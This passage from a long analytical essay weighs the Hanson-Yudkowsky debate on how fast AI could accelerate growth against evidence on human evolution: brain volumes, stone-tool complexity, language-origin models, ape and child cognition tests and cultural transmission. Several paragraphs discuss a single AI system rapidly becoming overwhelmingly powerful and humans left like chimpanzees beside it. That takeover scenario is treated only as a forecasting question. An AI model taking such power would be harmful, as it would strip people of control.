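Yudkowsky objects that people can choose different reference classes, the sets of past cases they compare a new case to. Hanson compares AI to farming and industry, while Yudkowsky thinks the start of life and the arrival of human brains are closer matches. The inventor Ray Kurzweil prefers Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips. Yudkowsky calls the resulting arguments "reference class tennis".

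Yudkowsky lists many historical curves that support different conclusions. Exponentially more computing power has brought only steady gains in chess ratings. The number of scientific papers has grown exponentially, but he doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than in the 40 years before. But exponentially growing investment in chips has produced even faster growth in what they can do. He concludes that researchers should look for a causal model that would explain all of these curves, rather than use any one of them as the template.

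His other objection is based on an argument by the economist Robert Lucas. In the 1970s, economists knew that unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher. When the US central bank accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect the inflation, and the pattern shifted. Lucas argued that to predict the effect of a new policy, economists need to model the causes of such patterns, because the policy may change the patterns.

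Yudkowsky makes the same argument about minds. Human brains working at a roughly constant speed produced all the technological growth on record, so a trend in that growth need not continue once faster minds do the work. Suppose human engineers double the speed of computers every 18 months. If the engineers themselves ran on those computers, each doubling would take half as long as the last, as in Christiano's example, and all the doublings would fit into 36 months. Yudkowsky does not take this as a literal forecast, but he thinks progress would surely be faster than the old trend.

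He also complained that Hanson would predict the same one-month doubling time whether the next innovation was a self-improving AI or a series of drugs that each added five IQ points. Hanson replied that his estimate covered all the possibilities, since he did not know which innovation would come next. That is a fair defence, but it makes the estimate less useful to anyone who has good reason to think the next innovation will be AI that does research, because Hanson's ratios don't take that information into account. Hanson himself saw a chance of between a quarter and a half that his series would not continue roughly as before.

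Hanson's broader answer is that people forecast badly when they imagine a process in detail. In experiments that Yudkowsky also cites, people predicted when they would finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recalled when they had finished the year before. Hanson argues that new theories are easy to invent, so we should insist that new abstractions "first show their value nearby", on familiar cases. Economists have tested their ideas about growth this way for decades.

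Hanson also tried to test Yudkowsky's claim that the greatest changes come when the process that creates new designs itself changes, as when human culture joined natural selection. He took this to mean that the arrival of humans should have raised growth rates far more than farming or industry did, but the three speed-ups look similar. Yudkowsky replied that growth was the wrong measure. A new kind of wolf might use 10 per cent more energy to be 20 per cent better at hunting, and the prey could then feed fewer wolves. Hanson had already asked why anyone should expect the next such change to cause a speed-up if earlier ones had not caused the past speed-ups.

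Yudkowsky's reply protects his theory from that test, but leaves it with no past successes to support it. Economists' models have passed more tests, but mostly within the industrial mode and always with human workers, so those tests did not cover the kind of change in dispute. The Lucas critique gives much more reason to doubt Hanson's figure of a week or two than to doubt that growth would speed up, which both men expected.

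### One system or the whole economy

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about whether a single AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent.

Hanson expects an economy-wide speed-up mainly because useful ideas spread beyond the people who first have them. Farming and industry could spread by imitation, so people who adopted them late still gained a great deal. The advantages of early humans could not spread to chimpanzees, because species cannot easily exchange genes and chimpanzees could not copy what humans did. In Hanson's account, culture brings little benefit until it has enough support, which humans had in language, free hands and wider ranges. He does not think the human transition required a major redesign of the brain. The human population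 began to grow faster, rather than jumping at once.

Hanson gives Douglas Engelbart as an example of how hard it is for one team to get far ahead of the others. In the 1960s Engelbart led a group that built computer tools partly to help it build better tools. In 1968 the group demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext, years ahead of nearly everyone. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thinks it did not keep pulling ahead because good tools need thousands of small insights from many builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the comparison missed the point because tools like the mouse do not improve their inventors' brains.

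Yudkowsky also pointed out that AIs could share improvements and still leave humans behind, because a person cannot install a better algorithm in their cortex. This is a serious objection to finding Hanson's picture reassuring. Leaks between AI companies would stop one system from dominating the others, but humans as a whole could still end up in the chimpanzees' position.

In a live debate in 2011, Hanson accepted that a faster advance is more likely to stay with one team if all other speeds are the same, but he added that its speed relative to the rest of the economy is what matters. Suppose one group enters a new growth mode six months before its rivals. If output in that mode doubles every 15 years, the group grows by about 2 per cent before its rivals start, compared with about 8,000-fold if output doubles every two weeks. An economy-wide speed-up as fast as the one Hanson describes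 could therefore make an ordinary lead decisive unless copying sped up almost as much.

### What has changed since 1998

Hanson's forecast has varied considerably. In a June 1998 announcement, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he expected a new growth mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. By 2000 his paper gave a doubling time of a week or two. In the abstract of a later version, *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, he wrote more cautiously that history "weakly suggests" a mode with a doubling time measured in days within the next century. In 2008 he wrote of a doubling time of a week to a month, after a transition of a few years at most.

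In *AI risk again*, from March 2023, Hanson placed the transition in "the next few centuries". He expected it to last about a decade, after which the economy might double every few months or faster. One reason he gave was that a fully automated factory could already double itself in a few months. He thought a decade would leave plenty of time for ordinary testing to find AI systems that did not do what their owners wanted. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply, traces the forecast to the table of growth modes. On that model, a transition to a two-month doubling time would indeed take about 11 years if it were as gradual as the transition to industry, but only about five months if it were as sharp as the transition to farming.

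Hanson conceded in the same post that a single innovation probably lay behind each of the human, farming and industrial revolutions. But he argued that large parts of the existing world grew together during each one, and no tiny part suddenly wiped out the rest. That is true of farming and industry, but harder to say of the human transition, in which one lineage pulled away from every other animal.

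Projecting a different trend can give a very different answer. On the podcast *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, a speaker said that Hanson likes to extrapolate the share of the economy that AI has automated. That share is so small that the method suggests full automation is centuries away, but the speaker rejected that conclusion.

Hanson's growth forecast is far higher than those that economists and AI companies were debating in 2026, even though people often treat him as a sceptic about AI. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, report predictions by AI insiders ranging from 10 to 100 per cent a year. They consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and think 4 or 5 per cent more reasonable. Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) describes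 three scenarios from Anthropic, the most extreme of which has growth of 15.4 per cent. An economy growing at that rate takes nearly five years to double, whereas one that doubled every three months would grow 16-fold in a year. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups still disagree widely because they start from different beliefs, which may not be about AI itself.

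Economists are cautious partly because of "weak links", which *A.I. and Our Economic Future* argues will probably slow any acceleration. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive, because people still do some of the work. In Hanson's formula, this corresponds to a value of *a* below zero, where the slower part of the economy increasingly limits growth and a fast new sector never comes to dominate. The value he fitted for industry, 0.094, is only just above zero.

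## How sudden the human transition was

Yudkowsky, Christiano, Soares and Hanson explain the human leap differently, but they all treat it as fast. Researchers can't test the intelligence of extinct species, so they rely on skulls, stone tools and DNA. These records point to different dates for a leap, and some show nothing that looks like one.

### Brain volume by species

Brains rot, but the space inside a fossil skull has nearly the same volume as the brain that filled it. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) gives average volumes for most known hominins. The chimpanzee average is 405 millilitres.

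| Species | Approximate age of the skulls | Average volume | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9 to 3 million years | 446 ml | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2 to 1.5 million years | 609 ml | 6 |
| *Homo ergaster* (Kenya) | 1.6 to 1.5 million years | 825 ml | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 1.3 million to 110,000 years | 959 ml | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000 to 200,000 years | 1,227 ml | 6 |
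| Neanderthals | 175,000 to 40,000 years | 1,415 ml | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, late ice age | over 12,000 years | 1,499 ml | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, today | | 1,330 ml | over 500 |

The only measurable skull from about seven million years ago held a brain of 360 to 370 ml. Brains therefore grew by only about a fifth in the first three or four million years of the human line, and then roughly tripled in size. They are now about 11 per cent smaller than in the late ice age, so a further increase in brain size did not make farming and spaceflight possible.

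Sorting the skulls by species and averaging brain size within each of the seven groups would produce seven steps even if brains had grown by the same tiny amount in every generation. To find out whether growth came in jumps, researchers need to look at the date of each skull as well as its species.

### Did brains grow in jumps?

Some palaeontologists think new species appeared with larger brains and then barely changed, a pattern called punctuated equilibrium. Others think brains grew gradually within each species.

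Du, Zipkin and colleagues (2018), in *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent*, compared six models of how average hominin brain volume changed between 3.2 million and 500,000 years ago. They used 94 fossils, according to Lab Manager's *Brain Size of Human Ancestors Evolved Gradually Over 3 Million Years*. In the three simple models, the average drifted at random, stayed around a fixed value or rose steadily. In the other three, it switched once from one pattern to another. The model of steady growth fitted the fossil data by far the best.

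They then divided the growth into three parts: growth within existing lineages, the appearance of larger-brained species, and the disappearance of smaller-brained ones. Growth within lineages made up 88 per cent of the total when they recognised few species and 64 per cent when they recognised more.

Such a smooth record could still hide bursts, because the researchers had to group skulls into periods of 200,000 or 300,000 years. To check for this, they calculated how much brains should grow under steady natural selection:

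growth factor = (1 + 0.00006 × 0.28)^t

Here 0.28 is a typical strength of selection from studies of many traits, 0.00006 represents how readily brain size responds to selection, and *t* is the number of generations. At this rate, brains should become 1.2 times as large in 300,000 years, or about 11,110 generations. Growth within lineages was slower than this in every period but one. Du and colleagues infer that selection for larger brains paused at times, but too briefly for the pauses to show up in the fossils.

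The same formula suggests that in a burst with typical selection and no pauses, brains would take about 65,000 generations, or 1.8 million years, to triple in size. With selection ten times as strong, tripling would still take around 180,000 years.

Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, also found that brains tended to get larger over time within a species. They had 285 skulls, but many of the dates, body weights and family relationships were uncertain, so they repeated each analysis on 1,000 versions of the data and 1,000 possible family trees. Once they accounted for body weight, they found no separate trend from earlier species to later ones. Brain size increased faster in more recent species, and fastest in Neanderthals. Püschel and colleagues think this acceleration fits a feedback in which larger brains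 and something else, such as social life, technology or language, each favoured more of the other.

Tattersall and colleagues argue instead that most increases in brain size came with new species. For example, they see no growth in *Homo ergaster* over some 800,000 years, and then a leap in Africa when *Homo heidelbergensis* arrived. Part of the disagreement is about which species the fossils belong to. Skulls from Java get larger over time, which counts as growth within *Homo erectus* if they all belong to that species. But some researchers think the youngest and largest skulls belong to a separate species, which would make much of that growth a difference between species. Du and colleagues' lower figure of 64 per cent suggests that recognising more species weakens the case for gradual growth without overturning it. But Tattersall and colleagues believe the fossils include more species than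 anyone can yet identify.

Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined 14 earlier studies into one series of 233 fossils. In this series, brain size changed little until about two million years ago, grew for half a million years, levelled off, and grew again from about 700,000 years ago. Du and colleagues could not have found this pattern, since none of their models allowed more than one switch. Gingerich's dates for these changes are imprecise, however, and the second period of growth could have started at any time between about 1.1 million and 400,000 years ago.

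The argument about AI doesn't depend much on which of these accounts is right. None of the studies found a jump in brain size that was sudden in the everyday sense, since even the shorter of Gingerich's two growth periods lasted about 20,000 generations. But the studies can't rule out a sudden change in the brain's wiring, which would leave hardly any trace in a skull.

### A revolution 50,000 years ago?

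For a long time, the best candidate for a sudden leap was a change in behaviour. In the European archaeological record, cave paintings, carvings, body ornaments and elaborate burials seemed to appear together between about 50,000 and 40,000 years ago, when *Homo sapiens* replaced the Neanderthals. The scientist and author Jared Diamond popularised the name "great leap forward" for this change. The archaeologist Richard Klein argued that a genetic change affecting the brain had caused it.

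A course handout on MIT OpenCourseWare quotes a version of this case. It says that only remains less than about 40,000 years old routinely show the ingenuity and social complexity of recent hunter-gatherers, and that fully modern behaviour probably began in Africa roughly 50,000 years ago. It adds that anyone claiming an earlier date would need "relatively large numbers of highly patterned objects" from undisturbed layers.

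McBrearty and Brooks (2000), in *The revolution that wasn't*, argued that the idea of a sudden revolution in human behaviour came from treating Europe as the standard. They found many of the same behaviours in Africa tens of thousands of years earlier, at sites widely separated in place and time. They linked the first signs of modern behaviour to toolmaking methods that appeared 250,000 to 300,000 years ago. If so, the change would look sudden in Europe because people arrived there with skills that had built up elsewhere.

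A sudden change could have happened even if these behaviours began in Africa. The spread of dates is stronger evidence against one. *The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language*, which argues for a late change, describes pigments and pierced shells from about 100,000 years ago, engraved plaques from about 80,000 years ago and hardened materials from about 72,000 years ago. These changes came faster than any earlier ones in the archaeological record, but they still took more than a thousand generations.

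McBrearty and Brooks look for the earliest example of each behaviour, while the case on the MIT handout is based on when the whole set became routine. If a practice leaves a trace at one site in 50, archaeologists with ten sites from a period will miss it about 82 per cent of the time, but with 500 sites they should find about ten examples. If populations grew, or if more sites survive from later periods, a practice that people had always followed at the same low rate could seem to begin suddenly.

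The researchers Eleanor Scerri and Manuel Will discussed a newer version of the gradual view on the podcast Many Minds. According to the host's summary, people probably had the same complex abilities for the last few hundred thousand years but expressed them only at some times and places, partly because population sizes changed. For example, a small group might invent and then lose a useful technique that a larger, better-connected population could have kept.

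The successful spread of *Homo sapiens* after about 70,000 years ago still needs to be explained. Earlier members of the species had already reached Eurasia, yet most of the ancestry of people outside Africa comes from a later expansion. *Lithic Miniaturization Provides a Signature of an MIS4-3 Southern Dispersal* links that expansion to very small stone tools and says the later migrants' competitive advantage needs "a compelling explanation". The range and numbers of *Homo sapiens* may therefore have changed quickly even if no new mental ability had just appeared.

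### Counting the steps in a stone tool

Stone tools cover a much longer period than art or ornaments, and researchers can compare them by the number of steps needed to make them. Paige and Perreault counted these steps in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began* (2024). Their *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years* (2023) lists 33 possible steps, such as turning the stone, preparing the surface to strike, or pressing flakes off instead of striking them off.

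To find when tools became too complex for one person to invent alone, the analysis needed a baseline for what is possible without cumulative culture. The baseline came from the tools of other primates and from experiments in which inexperienced people made stone tools or struck flakes from random points. In an earlier version of the analysis, in *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, Paige (2022) counted six steps in how some chimpanzees make sticks to fish for termites, including splitting the stick and fraying its end into a brush with their teeth. Random flaking took five steps.

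Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago* and ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) give the results for three periods:

- From 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago, tools took two to four steps, within the baseline range of one to six.
- From 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago, they took four to seven.
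- After that, they took five to 18.

The longest sequence grew by three steps between the first two periods and by 11 steps in the last 600,000 years. Paige and Perreault conclude that hominins relied on cumulative culture by 600,000 years ago, possibly before the ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans separated.

Paige's dissertation shows how uncertain the date of the upturn is. He looked for when new records for the length of tool-making sequences began to appear more often, and found that this probably happened between 740,000 and 40,000 years ago. But he had only 12 sequences from before about 770,000 years ago and 44 from after, and the longest sequence in a large sample will usually be longer than the longest in a small one. When he corrected for this and for errors in the data, the range widened to the last 3.39 million years, though the most likely dates were still in the last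 million.

He also assumed, as a first approximation, exactly one change of pace. A method that fits one turning point will tend to find one even if the curve bends gradually, so such an upturn is good evidence that toolmaking accelerated but weak evidence that it did so suddenly.

Other gaps could affect the result. Paige and Perreault's 2023 dataset has no sites from Asia, South America or West Africa. The anthropologist Alex Mesoudi points out in Scientific American that wooden structures, ropes and nets could be older than complex stone tools and have left no trace. If so, cumulative culture began earlier, and the rise would probably look more gradual.

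*A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found no gap in the early African record long enough to suggest that hominins ever forgot how to make stone tools. If they learned the skill from each other, they passed it on for more than a million years while hardly improving it. This would fit the limit described earlier, where culture stops growing once each generation loses as much as it adds. But separate groups may also have kept reinventing simple flaking, because people can discover it for themselves.

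Neanderthals make it harder to place a leap at the origin of *Homo sapiens*. Paige found that tools made by Neanderthals and their close relatives took nine to 13 steps to make, with a median of 10.5. Those of *Homo sapiens* before 12,000 years ago took seven to 15, with a median of ten. He compared only 17 sets of tools, so he could easily have missed a modest difference. *Expanding the causal menu* argues that archaeologists broadly agree on some real differences in technology and symbols between the two species. But Neanderthals died out despite having brains about as large as ours and tools about as complex, so neither brain size nor tool complexity explains why *Homo sapiens* came to dominate the planet.

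### Could one mutation have produced language?

Language might explain a leap that isn't visible in skulls. The linguist Noam Chomsky and the computer scientist Robert Berwick propose that human language depends on a single mental operation called Merge, which joins two items into a unit that can then be joined to something else. Merge can combine "red" with "boat", then "the" with "red boat", and so on without limit. Chomsky and Berwick argue that an individual either has this operation or doesn't, so one mutation must have produced it.

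Berwick and Chomsky's argument also depends on timing. *The mystery of language evolution* (2014), which they co-wrote with others, notes that early toolmakers improved their tools only sporadically and that signs of symbolic art appear well after the first *Homo sapiens*. They infer that language arose in a short period before people left Africa, leaving too little time for a series of mutations.

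de Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, accepted these assumptions and calculated what would follow. They assumed a period of about 100,000 years and an effective population of at most 15,000. (Effective population is the size of an idealised population, mating at random, that would evolve in the same way as the real one.) They then separated the chance that a mutation occurs from the chance that it spreads to everyone.

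A mutation that doubled its carriers' surviving offspring would spread easily. By their formula, it would have about a 49 per cent chance of reaching everyone, compared with 9 per cent for a mutation with a 10 per cent advantage. But large benefits are much rarer. In their model, the chance that a beneficial mutation gives an advantage of at least *s* is:

e^(−30s)

About 5 per cent of beneficial mutations would give an advantage of 10 per cent or more (*s* = 0.1), but only about one in ten trillion would double the number of offspring (*s* = 1). The larger mutation spreads about five times as readily, but this barely offsets its rarity.

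They also ran simulations in which successful mutations accumulated until their combined advantage reached 1. The total usually came from a fairly small number of mutations and almost never from just one. Nearly every simulation included at least one mutation with an advantage between 10 and 40 per cent. This counts against a single leap, but it doesn't favour a very long series of tiny changes either.

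The number 30 in the formula is uncertain because it comes from a small set of experiments on viruses. If it were 3, about 5 per cent of beneficial mutations would be large enough to double the number of offspring, and a single step would no longer seem absurd. The result also depends on the assumption that Merge was enormously useful. If Merge gave an advantage of only 10 per cent, one mutation could plausibly have produced it.

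But that more modest version would undermine Berwick and Chomsky's argument from timing. By the formula used earlier for Yudkowsky's example, a mutation with a 10 per cent advantage in a population of 15,000 takes about 190 generations to spread, or nearly 5,000 years. Once the right mutations had appeared, about 20 of them could spread one after another in 100,000 years, and more if they overlapped. There was enough time for several steps, so the short period doesn't imply that there was only one.

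Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, question the inference that a simple operation must have had a simple origin. Merge may be mathematically indivisible, but a brain could still need several biological changes to perform it. They also doubt that there was a great leap forward for the theory to explain.

Genetic evidence has not settled how sudden the transition was. De Boer and colleagues cite work showing that very few mutations are both new in the modern human line and present in everyone alive, and none of these is specifically linked to language. The single-mutation theory requires at least one that is. A gradual theory can work with fewer universal mutations, because some of the mutations that contribute to an ability may never spread to everyone. A series of mutations could also have had a sudden effect. If ten were needed, for example,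 the tenth could have made an abrupt difference.

### Which measure, and over what time?

In Gingerich's brain data, the apparent speed of change depends heavily on the period over which it is measured. Average brain size typically changed by about 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, similar to traits measured in living animals. If every change had been an increase, brains would have grown by more than 19,000 standard deviations over the 127,600 generations in his series, but they grew by only about 13. Nearly all the changes cancelled out, so the long-term rate was more than a thousand times slower than the short-term rate.

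How sudden the transition looks depends just as much on the choice of measure. The table below assumes 25 years to a generation, about four billion years of life on Earth, and a population of roughly five million when farming began and eight billion now.

| Measure | Total growth | Years taken | Average growth per generation | Share of life's history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain volume | 3 times | 3.2 million | 0.001% | 0.08% |
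| Steps in the most complex stone tools | 2.6 times | 600,000 | 0.004% | 0.015% |
| Population | 1,600 times | 10,000 | 1.9% | 0.00025% |
| Energy use | over 1,600 times | 10,000 | over 1.9% | 0.00025% |

Total energy use has grown by a larger factor than population, because people today each use far more energy than early farmers did.

The first two changes took so many generations that nobody alive at the time could have noticed them. Even population grew slowly on average, though it rose from about one billion to eight billion in only the last nine generations or so. All four changes look instantaneous as a share of life's history, but so would almost any recent change in a single group of animals. The speed of human evolution on that timescale is therefore not by itself evidence of a leap.

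The definition of a discontinuity used for technology gives a similar answer for stone tools. Between 1.8 million and 600,000 years ago, the longest sequence grew by three steps. At that pace, the next 11 steps would have taken about 4.4 million years, but they took 600,000. Progress accelerated greatly but did not come all at once.

It is more useful to compare the pace of change with the speed of natural selection. These records do not weaken the earlier point that everything since the start of farming came too quickly for selection to have redesigned the brain. The premise therefore holds up well if it means that learning is faster than the process that produced the learner.

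The threshold version is harder to defend, because nobody can say when humans crossed the threshold. Tools became more complex around 600,000 years ago, but brains may have been growing then too, so any leap may have come with a change in the brain. The evidence for a sudden change in ability around 50,000 years ago is much weaker than it once seemed. If the threshold came with *Homo sapiens*, the species still went more than 11,000 generations without farming.

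## Whether the human advantage lies in brains or in culture

The delay before people invented farming is hard to explain if all it took was a human brain. People must also have needed something else, probably knowledge built up over many generations, though climate and luck may have mattered too. A better AI design might bring another leap if brains account for most of the human advantage. But if shared knowledge accounts for most of it, the leap may have been a one-time gain that AI systems already benefit from when they learn from human writing.

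Some very old carvings suggest that people may have had the brains for something like writing tens of thousands of years before they had the knowledge to develop it. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* compares marks that hunter-gatherers carved in Central Europe over 40,000 years ago with protocuneiform, the forerunner of writing in Mesopotamia. The marks had roughly the same "information capacity" as the earliest protocuneiform, but less than its later stages. However, this capacity is only an upper limit on what the marks could have expressed, and nobody knows what they meant.

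### A large but ordinary primate brain

In 2009 a group led by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimated that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, that is about the number expected for a primate brain of that weight. The ratio of neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, to neurons elsewhere is also normal, and is higher in some other primates. Humans stand out in their total number of neurons, which is about three times that of gorillas and orangutans, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*.

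Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that the figure of 86 billion neurons comes from the brains of only four men, so the true average for men could be from 73 to 99 billion. Another group used the same method on five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion. The lightest of these brains (1,014 grams) had 72 billion neurons and the heaviest (1,403 grams) had 63 billion, so brain size may be a poor guide to the number of neurons within our species. But even 67 billion would be more than twice the number in a gorilla's brain, if the ape counts are right.

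Neuron counts also help answer Yudkowsky's question about why elephants, with their larger brains, did not become as intelligent as humans. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, but 97.5 per cent of them were in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. That leaves about 6 billion in the rest of the brain. The human cortex alone has about 16 billion, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, although other studies have found from 7 to 32 billion.

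These counts support the premise that human and ape brains are built on a similar plan, but they don't show how much a mind gains from having three times as many neurons.

### How more capacity could change what a mind can learn

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, argue that human information capacity grew enough to explain every apparent difference in kind between human and animal minds. They use "information capacity" to mean how much information a mind can store and pass between its parts in a given time. They reject "silver bullet" theories, which attribute human intelligence to one special ability such as grammar or understanding other minds. Their reasons are that other primates have simple versions of all these abilities and that proponents of these theories disagree about which one mattered.

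One of Cantlon and Piantadosi's examples is a test in which animals must learn to pick the odd one out of three objects to find food. Chimpanzees needed 2,208 trials to reach 90 per cent accuracy, monkeys 3,508, and children aged three to five only 203. But these children could already talk, and knowing the word "different" must help. Cantlon and Piantadosi report that chimpanzees who have learned symbols for "same" and "different" find it easier to reason about such relationships. The test therefore measures the effects of brains and culture together.

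Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that learners need enough memory to notice a pattern. To see that CDDC follows the same pattern as ABBA, a learner has to hold four items in mind at once. They used a computer model to find the shortest rule that would generate each possible sequence. For short sequences, the rule was usually no shorter than the sequence, so even a perfect learner could only memorise them. Learners could start to find useful patterns only when they could hold more than four or five items. In one tapping test, baboons did consistently better than chance with no more than three or four items, and humans with up to six.

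A smooth increase in memory could therefore let a species discover patterns that its ancestors would have missed however long they looked. This shows how a threshold could work, although its exact value presumably depends on which basic operations the model starts with. Language models passed this threshold long ago, since they can take in thousands of words at once.

There could be other thresholds above the human level. Most people can't understand the grammatical sentence "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed" without working it out slowly. Cantlon and Piantadosi think some patterns are too long or complex for humans to understand. An AI with more capacity might find them, but we don't know whether those patterns would be useful enough to cause a sudden jump.

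### Apes and small children take the same tests

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tried to separate general intelligence from the skills people need for culture. They gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children should have done better on all kinds of tasks if humans simply have more general intelligence, but mainly on the social tasks if humans have evolved special skills for learning from each other.

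| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Following gaze and understanding intentions | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes. In the copying task, an experimenter demonstrated the solution to a simple problem that was hard to guess. This task accounts for about two thirds of the children's lead in the social average. Leaving it out would cut their lead over the chimpanzees from 38 percentage points to about 20. Each participant had only three trials at copying, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

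Children and chimpanzees had similar average scores on the physical tasks, but the gap between them varied by task. Chimpanzees were much better at using a stick to reach a reward, with 74 per cent succeeding against 23 per cent of the children. The children did better on the other three tasks about causes, such as using a noise to work out where a reward was. Herrmann and colleagues accept that humans might have a general talent for understanding hidden causes, and that understanding other people's minds could be one use of it.

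The apes may also have been at a disadvantage because humans designed and ran the tests. Herrmann and colleagues reply that the children were shyer than the apes, and that neither boldness nor shyness predicted social scores. They also mention that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones. This shows that a species can be good at social tasks without being good at physical ones, but dogs may do well partly because they are used to people.

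Age makes the results harder to interpret. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, giving them four times as long as the children to learn about the physical world. A two-year-old who matches them may already be learning faster, and might pull ahead later even without much help from culture. Herrmann and colleagues would expect a child who grew up outside any culture to develop few distinctively human skills, but the experiment couldn't test this.

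Cantlon and Piantadosi offer another explanation for the social results. Good copying may depend on general capacity, because the learner has to keep up with someone else. In a study with a three-stage puzzle box, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys copied the first two stages, but only children copied the third. The tests are strong evidence that small children copy much better than apes, but weaker evidence that this skill evolved separately from the rest of human intelligence.

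### Stranded explorers and lost boats

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that human brilliance comes from people sharing information across communities and generations, according to Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023). A commenter on the online essay *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* summarises some of the evidence in Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*. European explorers died in places where hunter-gatherers knew how to live, unless the explorers could learn from them. The commenter adds that a physics degree would probably be little help in making bronze or stone tools.

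Henrich also describes societies that became small and isolated and then lost complex technologies, such as boats. There is no reason to think their members had become less intelligent. The societies had fewer people to invent things, remember how to make them and teach others.

These cases show that a human brain achieves much less without the right culture, but not that the right culture would be enough for an ape. Kanzi, a bonobo trained to use symbols, learned to understand sentences, but his own utterances were shorter on average than a two-year-old child's. The explorers could have learned from the local people how to survive, but a chimpanzee in their place could not have learned nearly as much.

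If human success needs both brains and culture, it may be impossible to say how much each contributed, just as we can't say how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. Each has probably also changed the other. In Henrich's account, cooking and other ways of preparing food allowed people to have smaller stomachs and bigger brains, and the bigger brains then made them better at culture.

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* gives another reason to doubt that intelligence alone brings power. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than leopards, but they don't control leopards, which sometimes kill them. The essay suggests that humans dominate other animals because of some difference in kind, and that there might or might not be a similar difference between humans and AI. Several commenters thought the difference between humans and other animals was the ability to accumulate knowledge.

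### Small gains in copying can bring large gains in culture

Kulveit pointed out that other animals also learn from each other, but *Conditions under which faithful cultural transmission through teaching promotes cumulative cultural evolution* takes the common view that only humans keep improving what they pass on.

Some animals come close to this. *Complex foraging behaviours in wild birds emerge from social learning* describes cranes and hoofed animals that had largely lost their migration routes by the time people returned them to the wild. Over several generations, they found routes again and made them straighter. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* shows that simulated animals can do something similar without sophisticated thought or communication. But a route can only get so straight, whereas human technology can keep improving in new ways.

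In experiments published in 2024, researchers trained chimpanzees and bumblebees to open puzzle boxes that others of their species had failed to open unaided. Other chimpanzees and bumblebees then learned the skill from the trained ones. This meets part of the usual definition of cumulative culture, because the animals learned something they apparently could not have invented. However, the experiments don't show that animals can create such a skill, since the researchers taught it to the first ones.

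The accuracy of copying may explain why animal cultures accumulate so little. Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, argue that small differences in accuracy can have large effects. Suppose one person teaches a skill to another, who copies it correctly with probability *p* and then teaches someone else, and so on. The expected number of people in the chain, including the first, is:

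1 + p + p² + p³ + … = 1/(1 − p)

| Chance of copying correctly | Expected length of the chain |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 100 |

Raising copying accuracy from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the length of the chain, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.55 makes the chain only about a tenth longer. The effect is even stronger for complicated skills. If a skill has ten steps and a learner gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, the whole skill is copied correctly only 60 per cent of the time, and the chain lasts for about 2.5 people. At 99.5 per cent per step, it lasts for about 20.

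A longer chain gives people more time to improve the skill. Suppose seven generations in every hundred add an improvement, and each failure to copy loses the latest one. If copying accuracy is 0.90, people lose ten improvements for every seven they make, so their culture stays close to where it started. If accuracy is 0.95, they lose only five for every seven they make, so their culture keeps growing. A smooth improvement in copying can therefore take a culture across the threshold between stagnation and growth.

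These examples give each learner only one teacher, and a skill that people pass on this way always disappears eventually. Enquist, Strimling and colleagues (2010), in *One cultural parent makes no culture*, show that more teachers make a great difference. If each person tries to learn from *n* people, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p* when the teacher has the skill, the share of people who know it settles at the value of *x* that satisfies:

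x = 1 − (1 − p × x)^n

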